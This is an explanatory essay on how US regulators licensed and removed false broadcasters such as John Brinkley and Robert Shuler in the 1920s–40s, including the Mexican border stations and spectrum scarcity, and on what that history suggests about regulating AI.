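# Early Radio Regulation and How Quickly Governments Can Adapt to AI

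## Radio's first rules and the comparison with AI

Radio broadcasting became a business in the United States in 1920, when Westinghouse opened station KDKA in Pittsburgh. Within two years more than 500 commercial stations were on the air, according to Nicholas Carr's essay *How to Fix Social Media* (The New Atlantis, 2021). The law at the time dealt mainly with messages between ships and the shore. Some of the new broadcasters sold worthless treatments or attacked their enemies by name. A federal commission gained the power to refuse them licences in 1927 and began using it around 1930.

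People now cite this history in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Officials lagged behind radio for some years and then brought it under control, and the argument is that they can do the same with software that produces convincing text, voices and pictures at almost no cost. Whether the comparison holds depends on what officials did about false broadcasts and whether governments have similar tools for AI.

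### Frequencies, stations and licences

A transmitter produces radio waves by feeding a rapidly alternating current into an aerial. The frequency is the number of alternations per second, usually counted in kilohertz, or thousands per second. A listener turns the dial to choose which frequency the receiver picks out. If two transmitters within range of the same listener use the same frequency or neighbouring ones, they cause interference, and the listener hears both programmes at once or a whistle on top of them. By the late 1920s the American broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz in steps of ten, which made 96 frequencies, six of which belonged to Canada.

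Radio was by then a generation old. Guglielmo Marconi reported hearing Morse code across the Atlantic in December 1901. For the next two decades, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lesson 4* (2026), wireless carried coded messages between named stations, so households had no reason to own a receiver. A broadcast station, by contrast, sends a programme to anyone who tunes in.

A radio licence is the government's permission to run a transmitter. Under section 4 of the Radio Act of 1927, reproduced on the website Early Radio History, the licensing commission assigned each station its frequency, set its power and hours, and could determine its location. Licences also expired, and at renewal the burden was on the station to show why it should keep its frequency.

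*How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), an American Historical Association pamphlet for soldiers, reports that 732 stations were trying to use 90 channels in 1927. The commission kept all but about 150 of them going by spacing stations apart, limiting their power and staggering their hours so that they could share frequencies.

Congress set up radio licensing in three steps. The Radio Act of 1912 (*An Act to regulate radio communication*, 1912) was the first American law to require stations to have a licence, but the Commerce Department, which issued the licences, could not refuse an applicant. The Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission (FRC), which could refuse applicants, as the Library of Congress' *Anniversary of the Radio Act of 1927, The Beginning of Broadcast Regulation* explains. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the FRC with the Federal Communications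 Commission (FCC), which still licenses American broadcasters.

Before 1927, anyone with a transmitter could get on the air by sending a postcard to the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, according to an article by Mark Goodman quoted in Infostory's *Reacting to New Technologies* (2018). The 1927 Act required stations to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a test that Congress kept in 1934 and never defined. Yet section 29 of the Act forbade the commission to censor programmes or interfere with free speech on the air. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) points out the tension between these two provisions. The commission could not censor broadcasts, but in practice it had to look at them to judge whether a station deserved its frequency.

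General-purpose AI means a model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task and that developers can build into many products. The model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on huge amounts of data. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Others publish them as open-weights models, which anyone with the right hardware can run or alter without asking. A false claim on the air in 1930 passed through a transmitter with a known address, whereas one made with AI may pass through a developer, an app, a user and a social media platform, any of which may be abroad.

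### Four kinds of falsehood

Misinformation means false or misleading claims presented as true, whether or not the speaker knows they are false. Radio carried misinformation before it carried programmes. Carr, drawing on the historian Hugh Slotten, describes navy officers complaining that amateurs sent fake distress calls or posed as commanders and dispatched ships on fraudulent missions. Section 7 of the 1912 Act prohibited false or fraudulent signals, according to the US Code notes on Justia. Broadcasting later carried other kinds of falsehood into people's homes, and an official well equipped to deal with one kind might be useless against the next.

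Fraudulent health claims were the clearest case. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, used his own station to promote goat-gland transplants for impotence and to prescribe medicines to listeners he had never examined. Investigators can check such claims against what happened to patients, and few respected people will defend them. Samples and Matzko, who are generally harsh critics of the commission, concede that Brinkley was an easy target because his fraud was so outrageous.

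Defamation is a false statement that damages an identifiable person's reputation. The injured person can sue, which lets a court judge the claim. But defamation proved hard to identify on the radio. The Los Angeles minister Robert Shuler lost his station after several dozen of his opponents, including a former mayor, testified against him. Yet a jury had already sided with Shuler when that mayor sued him, and the district attorney he had accused of being controlled by businessmen was convicted of bribery. A regulator who acts on complaints from the people a speaker attacks can easily remove a speaker who was right.

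There is no agreed judge of political falsehood. Officials who rule on a political claim generally owe their posts to one side of the dispute. This gives them a reason to stay out of it and makes others reasonably worry that they won't. The usual radio example of political falsehood is Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a mass following in the 1930s. Smithsonian Magazine credits private media companies, not the government, with stepping in to silence him in 1938.

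Listeners can also mistake fiction for news, even when nobody is lying. Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds* imitated news bulletins, and some listeners believed that an invasion was under way. An article in The American Conservative on William Elliot Hazelgrove's book *Dead Air* describes the broadcast sending a panicking public into the streets, but the number of people who panicked is much less certain than the episode's fame suggests.

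Each kind has an AI counterpart. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice or invent a crime for a real person, and in 2024 a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told voters to save their vote for the general election. Reason's *What the Past Can Teach Us About Our AI Fears* treats that call as reassuring, since people easily spotted the fake and officials fined the man behind it. This is weak reassurance, because nobody would have identified a fake that fooled everyone. The article argues more convincingly that loosely written rules on AI in elections could outlaw parody and memes, and so punish people who, like Welles, were putting on a show.

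### What it would mean to have tamed radio

The line beneath the title of Carr's essay reads "American democracy tamed it." To check whether that happened in a given case, one can ask at least three things: whether the speaker went off the air, whether the speaker's reach fell, and whether the harm fell.

Court and commission records show whether a speaker was removed, since a licence ends on a known date and the file usually gives the reason. Reach is harder to measure. It requires audience figures from before and after the removal, including those for whatever outlet the speaker turned to next, because a man who lost his station could still buy time on someone else's or build a new one across a border. Harm means what the falsehood did to people, such as botched operations, ruined reputations or changed votes. It may continue after the speaker has gone if listeners find another quack, or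 fall while he is still broadcasting if newspapers and medical societies expose him. Carr says the country met the challenge of broadcasting "haltingly but effectively", but his main evidence on falsehood is that the commission took away Brinkley's licence and an appeals court agreed, which clearly shows removal, but only of one man.

A better measure than any of these would be the share of what Americans heard on the radio that was false, before and after the commission was created. Nobody has measured this for the 1920s or the 1930s, and probably nobody can, since most early programmes were broadcast live and not recorded. The surviving records of hearings and appeals preserve the words of broadcasters who had attracted complaints, so they are a poor sample of what people usually heard.

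Because of this gap, there is no basis for claiming that radio became more truthful after 1927, or that licensing made it so. Nor can anyone compare the amount of falsehood on early radio with the amount AI produces now. The number of stations that closed is not a substitute measure, because the commission was thinning out a crowded band and most closures are not evidence about lying. The remaining evidence concerns particular broadcasters, sometimes with audience figures (Shuler had some 600,000 regular listeners in 1930), and particular broadcasts whose effects on votes or violence economists have since tried to estimate.

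### The argument in five premises

Comparisons between early radio and newer technologies go wrong easily. A writer for the Herbert Hoover presidential library, in the National Archives' *When New Communications Media Reach Maturity* (2020), compares 1920s radio with the internet but calls it perilous to draw analogies too closely from history. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) makes this kind of mistake. It uses radio before 1912 as its example of a technology without enough rules, and says the resulting disorder contributed significantly to the sinking of the Titanic. In Carr's account, amateurs' messages interfered with the rescue and some amateurs spread a false report that the ship was under tow, but both happened after the ship hit the iceberg. The error matters because it blames missing regulation for the sinking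 rather than for the muddled rescue.

It helps, then, to write the hopeful argument out in full:

1. Regulators curbed falsehood on the radio.
2. They did it through licensing, which the scarcity of frequencies made possible and lawful.
3. Rules on content, meaning what a station may, must or must not say, did part of the work.
4. Regulators acted soon enough to matter.
5. AI gives governments a comparable hold.

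The conclusion is that governments can adapt to AI in time.

The first four premises are about the past, and all of them could be true but irrelevant to AI if the fifth is false. According to the second, scarcity gave officials a practical reason to choose among applicants and gave courts a reason to accept controls on broadcasters that they would not have accepted on newspapers. A government that wanted the same control over AI would need a chokepoint, a point that every provider must pass through and that the government can close, and a legal ground for closing it. The argument depends least on the third premise. If content rules did little, the argument has to rely more on licensing, but it still holds. On the fourth premise, the FRC was created a little over six years after KDKA opened, and whether that was quick depends on how much damage a medium can do in that time.

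Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that governments *can* adapt, because one success is little evidence of how often they do.

Writers who find the radio story encouraging tend to keep some of these premises and drop others. Carr, who was writing about social media, wants a Digital Communications Act that would protect private messages and apply the public interest standard to anyone who in effect broadcasts online. He accepts that fibre-optic networks are abundant where spectrum was scarce, and he thinks formal licensing, which enforced the standard for radio, may be unnecessary. He would also narrow the legal shield that protects web companies from liability for what their users post. This would give injured people more chance to sue, but lawsuits differ from a commission's power to shut a station.

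In *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission*, an opinion piece written before the 2026 midterm elections, the retired engineer Topper argues that Congress declared the airwaves a public asset although nobody can physically own them, so it could do the same for knowledge in the public domain and appoint a commission as its trustee. The commission would ensure that AI systems' conclusions are truthful and lawful. This goes further than radio law did, since neither the 1927 nor the 1934 Act imposed a general duty of truthfulness on broadcasters. Topper also doesn't address why declaring the airwaves public had a practical effect. Two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, so somebody had to choose between them, whereas any number of developers can train on the same public text without interfering with each other.

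The AI industry proposed something closer to radio's licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. That licence would apply to whoever builds a powerful model, whereas radio's applied to whoever ran the station, which in Brinkley's case was the same person who told the lies on air.

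Others see the same history as a warning. The Washington Examiner's *FDR weaponized the airwaves. Now Trump's FCC is doing it again* (2026) likens the present FCC chairman's interventions in broadcasting to the Roosevelt administration's use of its regulatory power to make radio friendlier to the New Deal. Samples and Matzko go back further, to the FRC, which won a precedent against Brinkley, an obvious fraud, and then used it to take away the station of Shuler, a minister who had helped bring down corrupt officials. Their objection depends on the commission having been able to take people off the air, since otherwise it would have been no danger to dissenters. They and Carr therefore agree that it removed broadcasters, and their dispute is over who those broadcasters were.

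## How licensing removed false broadcasters, and where they went

The Federal Radio Commission took Brinkley and Shuler off the air by refusing to renew their licences when they expired, rather than by prosecuting them or cancelling the licences. The courts upheld both refusals. Shuler's station never came back. Brinkley was broadcasting from Mexico within the year, at far higher power, and he kept a station there for most of the next decade.

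### Asking for the frequency back

The 1927 Act allowed licences of up to three years, but in 1930 the commission was issuing them for three months, so a station had to reapply for its frequency four times a year. By 1933 the term was six months, according to *Mexico Pulls a Fast One Before the Conference Begins* (1933) in the trade newsletter Heinl Radio Business Letter. The term then rose to one year, then two, and reached three by 1946, according to the American Historical Association.

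The renewal form that Brinkley's company filed in March 1930 is in the printed record of its appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission* (1930). Most of its 37 numbered items are about engineering. Applicants also had to state how the station divided its time between entertainment, religion, education and so on, give "definite facts" to show why its continued operation would serve the public, and, in the last item, give up any claim to a frequency based on having used it before. In response to the request for "definite facts", the company wrote that its station, KFKB, was the only one in Kansas that could serve the western half of the state at all times. Six months later, Shuler responded to the same request by writing that his broadcasts had "thrown the pitiless spotlight of publicity on corrupt public officials", according to *"Fighting Bob" Shuler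 and KGEF* (Orbison, 1975), a thesis that draws on the hearing transcripts.

If the commissioners could not conclude that renewal would serve the public interest, the Act required them to offer a hearing. They kept the station on the air with temporary permits in the meantime. The commission's notice to KFKB, dated 5 May 1930, gave the station fifteen days to prepare, although the company said it was entitled to twenty under the commission's own orders. The commission accused the station of drifting off its frequency and of broadcasting indecent language and false statements, and warned that it might rely on other grounds as well. When the company's lawyers asked for details of the charges and more time, the commission replied that it did not make a practice of handing over its evidence in advance. At the hearing, the commission's lawyer dropped the frequency charge for lack of evidence,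 but the station had already paid an engineer to rebut it.

Because the burden was on the station, Brinkley had to show that the country was better off with KFKB on the air. A doubtful commissioner could vote no without showing that Brinkley had told any particular lie.

A station that lost could appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, but Congress had just made appeals much less useful. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* explains that the 1927 Act let the appeals court take fresh evidence and revise the commission's decision as it thought just. In 1930 the Supreme Court ruled that this made the appeals court a second, superior commission, whose decisions the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction to review. Congress then confined the appeals court to questions of law. The commission's findings of fact stood if substantial evidence supported them, unless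 they were clearly arbitrary or capricious. In 1938 a radio expert called the chances of a successful appeal "infinitesimal", since the court had set aside the commission's findings once in seven years. Around that time the judges began asking for the specific facts behind each conclusion, but this came too late to help Brinkley or Shuler.

### Brinkley's question box

KFKB was popular enough to win a national poll by the magazine Radio Digest in 1929, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Brinkley, John Richard*, with a mix of country music, market reports, college lectures and free airtime for politicians. Brinkley also spent an hour and a half a day reading out symptoms from listeners' letters, diagnosing the listeners and prescribing for them, in what he called the medical question box.

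Brinkley's medicines had numbers instead of names. Only druggists in his own association stocked them, and the druggists paid a fee on each sale of some of them. In the broadcast of 1 April 1930, he prescribed for 44 patients and told 34 of them to buy between one and four of his preparations. *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (Robb, 1931), the opinion that decided the appeal, quotes two of his answers as typical. In one, he recommended Nos. 80, 50 and 64 and plenty of water to a listener who he thought probably had kidney stones.

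From February to April 1930 the station took in $37,901, about 91 per cent of it from the druggists' association ($27,856) and Brinkley's hospital ($6,500). Its other income, $3,545, would have covered roughly a tenth of its spending. A company owned KFKB on paper, and Brinkley held only 3 of its 1,000 shares (his wife had 381), but the commission and the court both found that he controlled it.

On 13 June 1930 the commissioners voted three to two against renewing KFKB's licence. The two dissenters included Ira Robinson, who had presided over the hearing. They would have given the station a probationary licence on condition that Brinkley stopped prescribing on the air. Robinson saw the rest of KFKB's broadcasting as ordinary sponsorship, like that of the stations large electrical companies ran to promote their business.

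The majority had three grounds. Answering individual patients was private, point-to-point communication, which an international convention of 1927 did not allow on a broadcasting licence. Prescribing for people the doctor had never seen was "inimical to the public health and safety". And Brinkley ran the station only in his personal interest. The majority did not rule on whether his medicines or his goat-gland operation worked, although the notice of 5 May had mentioned false statements and the hearing took evidence about the operation. It did not need to, because a doctor who diagnoses strangers by post is dangerous whether or not No. 80 does anything for kidney stones. Brinkley was deceiving his listeners, but the commission could remove him without ruling that he had, because he had also broken a rule of medical practice. To remove a broadcaster whose only fault was saying false things,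 a regulator would have to rule that they were false.

KFKB's lawyers argued that this was censorship, which section 29 of the Radio Act forbade. Robb reconciled section 29 with the public interest standard by defining censorship narrowly, as scrutiny of a programme before it is broadcast. The commission had read none of Brinkley's talks in advance. It had only considered his past broadcasts as evidence of what he would do with another licence, "which is not censorship". Robb supported this inference by quoting the Gospel of Matthew, "by their fruits ye shall know them".

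The distinction is real, because a censor can stop something from ever being heard, whereas KFKB's listeners heard all of it. But a broadcaster who must reapply every three months knows that today's programme will be evidence in the next application, and that seems likely to restrain him at least as much as a censor would. The legal survey in the Variety radio directory (1939) still maintained that Congress plainly intended the commission to have no power over programme content.

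Brinkley stayed on the air while he appealed, because the court suspended the commission's order. The court ruled against him on 2 February 1931. Kansas had also revoked his medical licence in 1930. He ran for governor that year, hoping to appoint a new medical board, but lost.

### Shuler's three hours a week

Robert Shuler's station, KGEF, broadcast about 23 hours a week, and Shuler spoke for about three of them. He used that time to name people in Los Angeles he considered corrupt. By the time he applied to renew the station's license in September 1930, several of those people had complained to Washington.

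In January 1931 the commission sent its chief examiner, Ellis Yost, to Los Angeles for its first hearing outside Washington, which was also the first in which the commission was not the complainant. A local businessman, George Lyon, presented the case against Shuler with a lawyer he had trouble paying. Ninety witnesses testified, and the record ran to a thousand pages. Yost concluded that Shuler seemed to have broadcast damaging statements without checking whether they were true, but he recommended renewing the license. He wrote that the censorship clause left the commission no way to bar only Shuler's talks, and that the talks were not harmful enough to outweigh everything else KGEF did for the public. Lyon's lawyers replied that the same reasoning would make a hero of Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British, because he had been a model soldier for years before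 his one betrayal.

Yost had identified a weakness in licensing. The commission could take away a whole station or leave it alone, but it could not lawfully remove three hours a week.

Lyon asked the commissioners to hear the case themselves. By his own later account, some of the evidence that persuaded them was misleading. Shuler's opponents had advertised a public meeting against him, but he urged his supporters to go, and they made up about 95 per cent of the crowd of 60,000. The next morning, newspapers hostile to Shuler reported that 60,000 people had attended an anti-Shuler meeting, and Lyon's side sent the clippings to Washington without correcting them. Shuler then hurt his case at the oral argument by referring to a Catholic commissioner when there wasn't one, and Lyon's lawyer said this was typical of how Shuler handled facts.

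On 13 November 1931 the commission overruled Yost and closed the station at once. Its decision listed ten grounds. Several were complaints that Shuler stirred up religious strife, attacked officials without trying to verify the charges, and resorted to innuendo when he had no facts. Others were that Los Angeles already had eighteen other stations and that closing KGEF would free 1,300 kilohertz for use elsewhere. Orbison notes that the decision left out Shuler's defences of the broadcasts it cited. The commission notified Shuler by a collect telegram that cost him $4.77. He asked his followers to send him that amount, and by the following March their $4.77 donations had raised $14,000 for the appeal.

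Shuler's lead lawyer on appeal, Louis Caldwell, had once been the commission's lawyer. He argued that the commission was censoring what Shuler would say in future by punishing him for what he had already said. Caldwell relied on *Near v. Minnesota*, the 1931 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a court order that had shut a newspaper for printing scandalous accusations. He said a radio station deserved the same protection.

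The court disagreed. Groner (1932), in *Trinity Methodist Church v. Federal Radio Commission*, held that the government may refuse to renew the licence of someone who has used it to broadcast "defamatory and untrue matter". Shuler could go on criticising anyone he liked, subject to being sued, but he had no right to do it over the air. Groner based this mainly on Congress's power over interstate commerce, and partly on the limited number of channels, which had made licensing necessary.

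In finding the broadcasts untrue, the court relied on Shuler's failure to support his accusations. Groner went through those against judges, the bar association, the board of health and a labour hall that Shuler had called a bootlegging and gambling joint. He observed that Shuler, when asked to justify them, could say only that they expressed his own sentiments. This did not prove the accusations false, but that did not help Shuler because the burden was on the station. In a worse incident that Groner also reported, Shuler announced that he had damaging information about an unnamed man and would reveal it unless he received a contribution of a hundred dollars, and several people paid.

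Groner cited the Brinkley decision as precedent, although Shuler, unlike Brinkley, had been right about some things. Orbison concluded that Shuler may have lost his station because of political pressure and that the decision may have violated his right to free speech.

Because the appeals court refused to suspend the order, KGEF stayed silent throughout the appeal, and in January 1933 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Shuler's reach fell when he lost his radio audience, leaving him with a church of about 4,200 members and a magazine, which he began to enlarge. His influence faded more slowly. He ran for the US Senate in 1932 and lost, but for several years afterwards people lined up for blocks at his church to see the sample ballots he had filled in and pinned to the door. It is impossible to say whether the harm also fell without knowing how many of his accusations were false,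 and neither the commission nor the court tried to separate the true ones from the false.

### Baker, and the stations that kept their licences

Norman Baker ran a cancer clinic in Iowa and promoted it on his own station, KTNT. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1931. According to Mexico News Daily, he followed Brinkley to the border and opened a station called XENT, with offices in Laredo, Texas, and a transmitter across the river in Nuevo Laredo. This let him keep broadcasting to American listeners. A federal court convicted him of mail fraud over his cancer cure in 1940, but the Mexican government's station list for April 1941 still included XENT, at 50,000 watts.

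It is hard to establish how many other stations lost their licences over what they broadcast, because the commission could give several reasons for a decision. Its decision to close KGEF, for example, cites both Shuler's accusations and the surplus of stations in Los Angeles. Other cases are less clear. NAB Reports (1933) records that in 1933 the commission refused to renew the licence of WOQ in Kansas City, against its examiner's advice, while giving full time to a Wichita station that had been allowed only five-sevenths of the hours. The commission may have been judging WOQ's programmes or only sharing out hours. Historians of early radio keep returning to the cases of Brinkley, Shuler and Baker, which are few compared with the hundreds of stations that went on broadcasting.

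The commission could also put pressure on a station without closing it. Its annual report for 1928 warned stations against filling their time with private matters that listeners found distasteful. In 1932 the commission gave KTM in Los Angeles only a temporary licence while it investigated the station's programmes, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting. Hearings were also expensive, even for the winner. Lyon's side owed its lawyer as much as $8,500 when the Los Angeles hearing ended, and Shuler needed donations from all over the city to defend himself.

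Station managers who followed these cases had good reason to be careful, but it is unclear whether they became more careful, or whether they became more truthful or merely blander. The commission's files contain no trace of the programmes that managers were too frightened to air, so deterrence could have been the largest effect of licensing or a negligible one.

The FCC could punish a station more easily for lying to it than for lying to listeners. It refused to renew station WOKO's licence because the station had made false statements to it, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, even though the concealed facts might have been immaterial. The FCC could check WOKO's statements against its own records, but nobody could check a sermon or the claims made for a tonic that way.

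### The border stations

Brinkley's new station, XER, began broadcasting in 1931 from Villa Acuña, a small Mexican town on the Rio Grande opposite Del Rio, Texas. According to Mexico News Daily, the United States and Canada had divided the long-range frequencies between themselves and left Mexico out, so the Mexican government had little interest in keeping American channels clear and was willing to let him in.

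Before the commission made Brinkley move, his station KFKB had used 5,000 watts. By the summer of 1933 his new station, XER, was using between 75,000 and 100,000, about twice as much as any station in the United States regularly used, according to Heinl Radio Business Letter. Signal strength at a given distance rises with the square root of power, so this would have made his signal about four times as strong.

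At first Brinkley spoke to his Mexican station from the United States, down a telephone line from Kansas and later from a studio in a Del Rio hotel, according to the Whitehead Museum's *Radio XER & XERA*. Congress tried to stop this with Section 325 of the Communications Act of 1934, which made it unlawful, without a permit from the FCC, to run a studio in the United States that fed a foreign station Americans could regularly receive. Brinkley got around the ban by recording his talks on aluminium discs and shipping them across the river. The museum places both the ban and the discs before XER closed in February 1934, but the Act did not become law until June. The ban can therefore only have affected his later broadcasts, and he may have begun recording because of Mexico's own rules.

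Those rules dated from mid-1933. Mexico required government permission for any broadcast about medicine or health and prohibited foreign studios, which the newsletter described as a direct slap at Brinkley. The undated TIME report gives more reasons for closing XER: it overran its hours, broadcast only in English, advertised Brinkley's medical services without a Mexican licence, and intruded on the channels of weaker American stations. Brinkley got an injunction, and when a higher court quashed it he kept broadcasting. The inspector who came to enforce the order left after villagers threatened to lynch him, and returned a few days later with troops. Mexico News Daily attributes the closure to unpaid taxes, and both explanations could be true.

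XER had been a legal station in Mexico, but closing it still took soldiers. Brinkley then broadcast his programmes on other border stations until December 1935, when he was back in Villa Acuña with a new station, XERA.

The United States complained to Mexico about interference. The State Department's *Representations respecting interference with radio stations in the United States* lists seven messages between the Secretary of State and the American ambassador in Mexico in 1935, all under that heading. A government can object to a foreign signal that drowns out its own stations without arguing about whether a tonic advertised on the air works.

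The governments of the region solved the problem with a bargain over frequencies, the *North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement* (1937), signed at Havana in December 1937. Mexico received a recognised share of the channels for the first time and agreed in return to bring its border broadcasters under control. Variety (1939) put that share at fifteen of the channels set aside for larger stations. The United States made concessions too. By one estimate, in Heinl Radio Business Letter (1940), more than 650 of its 814 stations would have to change frequency, most of them only slightly. The agreement took effect on 29 March 1941, the same day as a separate agreement that the United States and Mexico had reached by exchanging notes the previous August, which the State Department published as *Mexico. Radio broadcasting, agreement between United States and Mexico* (1941).

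Reports from the time suggest that XERA closed in the spring of 1941, though some later accounts say 1939 and the archival database SNAC (2016) says late 1941. Variety reported XERA on 840 kilohertz in December 1939, and a New Zealand column in *Radio Review* still listed it there in March 1940. On 31 March 1941, *Changed Wavelengths* (1941), in the New Zealand Herald, reported that the powerful border stations would be forced off the air. Three weeks later Broadcasting (1941) referred to "the former XERA", which the new Mexican list showed without a frequency, and doubted whether Brinkley would run it again. By 14 May, according to Variety (1941), the station had been "at long last silenced". SNAC may still be right that Mexican officials finished dismantling it in early 1942.

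The station's power is just as uncertain. The Mexican list of 1941 gave 500,000 watts, the New Zealand column 250,000 authorised and about 180,000 in use, and Variety 150,000. Some popular accounts give a million watts, double the highest of these figures. Even the lowest figure is thirty times what Brinkley had in Kansas, but wattage is a poor guide to how many people were listening or believed what they heard.

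The commission's refusal in June 1930 took Brinkley off American frequencies within eight months, but silencing his station in Mexico took nearly eleven years. For most of that time his signal was stronger than before. He also kept treating patients, because Texas had licensed him as a doctor.

His business failed before his station did. The American Medical Association beat him in court in 1939, and former patients began to sue. By May 1941 he was bankrupt, and Variety (1941) reported that the trustees wanted to sell his personal property. He died a year later. The lawsuits probably did more than either government's radio officials to stop him from hurting people, because they took away the money and reputation that brought him patients.

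Some stations remained on the border after the 1941 changes. A 100,000-watt station at Reynosa, owned by a seller of mineral-water crystals, was ordered to move and change frequency but was still operating on its old channel. In 1942, Mexico authorised a new 150,000-watt station at Juárez over an American protest (Broadcasting, 1942). After the war, some of Brinkley's former associates reopened his old station as XERF, according to the Whitehead Museum's *Paul Kallinger*.

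One treaty of the period, the League of Nations convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace, did deal with falsehood. Governments signed it at Geneva in September 1936. Its third article required each party to stop any broadcast from its territory that was likely to harm good international understanding through statements that the people responsible knew, or should have known, were incorrect. Parties also had to correct such statements as soon as possible, even if the error was discovered only after the broadcast. These duties covered only falsehoods that could damage relations between countries, so they would not have applied to Brinkley's prescriptions. The convention left each government to police its own stations. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States did not join.

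## Spectrum scarcity: what it was and what it justified

Brinkley, Shuler and Baker lost their stations because they had to keep applying to the commission to renew their licenses, a requirement officials justified by the shortage of frequencies. The shortage was real, but it doesn't explain why a government commission should decide who broadcasts, or why licenses should expire every few months. Economists and historians have argued about this since 1959.

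### Eight stations to a channel

In 1927, 732 American stations shared 90 channels, an average of about eight per channel. By day, eight stations on one frequency often had plenty of room in a country nearly 3,000 miles across.

Distant stations could share an AM frequency more easily by day than at night. During the day, an AM signal travels mainly along the ground and fades with distance. After dark, changes in the upper atmosphere let it bounce back to earth hundreds of miles away, so stations in Iowa and Pennsylvania that did not interfere with each other at noon could do so in the evening, when most people wanted to listen. Transmitters of the 1920s also drifted in frequency. If one station was at 1,000 kilohertz and another at 1,001, a receiver that picked up both produced a steady whistle at the difference, 1,000 cycles a second. A station's signal could cause this whistle and spoil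 reception even where it was too weak for its own programme to be worth hearing, so the station caused interference over a much larger area than it served. Engineers could not yet aim a signal away from a distant rival, because American stations had no directional aerials until 1932.

The limit of 96 channels was partly a decision about what else the country wanted radio for, and the number of stations that could share those channels was not fixed. By November 1925 almost 600 stations were on the air and 175 applicants were waiting, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). A national conference of industry and officials considered making room for the newcomers by widening the band, which would take frequencies from other radio services, or by cutting every station's power and hours further. The conference opposed both and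 asked Congress for a law.

Officials also had no agreed measure of how much interference was too much. *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) recounts a US Navy report from 1899 that described a third station making two others' signals unintelligible. Yet international regulators did not define "harmful interference" until 1947, and the FCC adopted their definition the next year. Before then, the number of stations that could share a channel depended on how much interference engineers and commissioners thought listeners should tolerate.

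### Two orders of 1928

The commission first tried to reduce the number of stations. On 25 May 1928, under its General Order 32, it wrote to 164 of the more than 600 then operating. It told each station that the commission did not find that granting its application would serve the public interest. The commission would permanently refuse the application unless the station made "an affirmative showing" to the contrary at a hearing in Washington on 9 July. Thirty-six stations offered no defence and lost their licences on 1 August. Others merged, including six in Nebraska that became one.

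The commission eliminated 62 stations by its own count. Its list concentrated on the crowded areas around Chicago and New York, and the letter did not mention programmes. Most of the stations that closed were small and short of money, and a trip to Washington was expensive. One exception, a Chicago-area station owned mainly by a mortgage company, fought its closure in the federal courts and lost.

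That still left about six stations to a channel. General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, determined which stations would share each channel. It took effect at 3 a.m. on 11 November and moved most American stations to a new frequency.

| Type of channel | Number | Power limit | American stations on each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | Set later, usually 50,000 watts | Generally one at night, sometimes with distant, weaker or daytime-only stations |
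| Regional | 44 | 1,000 watts, or 5,000 on four of them | From 2 to 12 |
| Local | 6 | 100 watts | From 31 to 53 |

A 100-watt station caused no interference a few counties away, so the commission could reuse the same local frequencies across the country, and six channels held 256 stations. A 50,000-watt station could reach farms several states away at night, but only if almost no other station used its channel after dark. The commission therefore had to choose between wider coverage and more stations. It reserved 40 of its 90 channels for wide coverage, though it could have reserved 20 or 60.

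Congress also passed the Davis Amendment in March 1928, which required equal radio service for five zones of the country, so each zone got eight clear channels regardless of population. General Electric's station in Oakland, California, held one of the western zone's channels but had to limit its power to 7,500 watts so that the company's station in Schenectady, New York, could use the same frequency. A station in Lincoln, Nebraska, and one in Chicago shared a channel by carrying the same network programmes at night from closely synchronised transmitters.

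The three broadcasters whom the commission later removed all used shared channels. Brinkley's KFKB shared 1,050 kilohertz with the main station in Los Angeles, and Baker's KTNT shared 1,170 with the main station in Philadelphia. Shuler's 1,300 kilohertz was a regional channel with twelve American stations under the 1928 plan, which made it one of the two most crowded. Other broadcasters probably stood to gain when any of the three went off the air, regardless of what he had been saying.

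### From shortage to legal doctrine

People use the word scarcity for a physical limit, an excess of applicants and a legal argument, and those debating radio often switch between these meanings. The physical limit is the number of stations that listeners in one place can hear clearly with the equipment of the day. There is an excess of applicants when more people want licences than are available. The number of applicants depends on the price of a licence, and the government charged nothing. The legal argument is that because the government must refuse some applicants, it may impose conditions on broadcasters that it could not impose on newspapers.

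Licences did have a price, which buyers paid to existing holders. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) describes how, by the mid-1920s, people who wanted to broadcast commonly bought an existing station and asked the Commerce Department to transfer its licence, which the department usually did. At a Senate hearing in January 1926, James Couzens of Michigan objected that a rich buyer could take over broadcasting in a whole city this way. He did not mind owners selling their equipment, but he opposed "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast".

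The courts built the legal argument in stages. The appeals court that ruled against Shuler in 1932 mentioned the limited number of channels mainly in passing. A year later the Supreme Court, in an opinion that NAB Reports reprinted, gave "the limited number of available broadcasting frequencies" as the reason for the whole licensing system. Neither ruling used the shortage to answer a full First Amendment challenge, but the Supreme Court did so in 1943.

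The 1943 case was about contracts between radio networks and their affiliated stations. At the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to national networks, and these stations used more than 97 per cent of all night-time broadcasting power. Their contracts often barred them from carrying any other network's programmes. When the Mutual network won exclusive rights to the 1939 World Series, NBC and CBS held their affiliates to these clauses, and thousands of people could not hear the games. The FCC did not license networks, but stations could not operate without its licence. In 1941 it therefore announced that it would license no station that signed such a contract.

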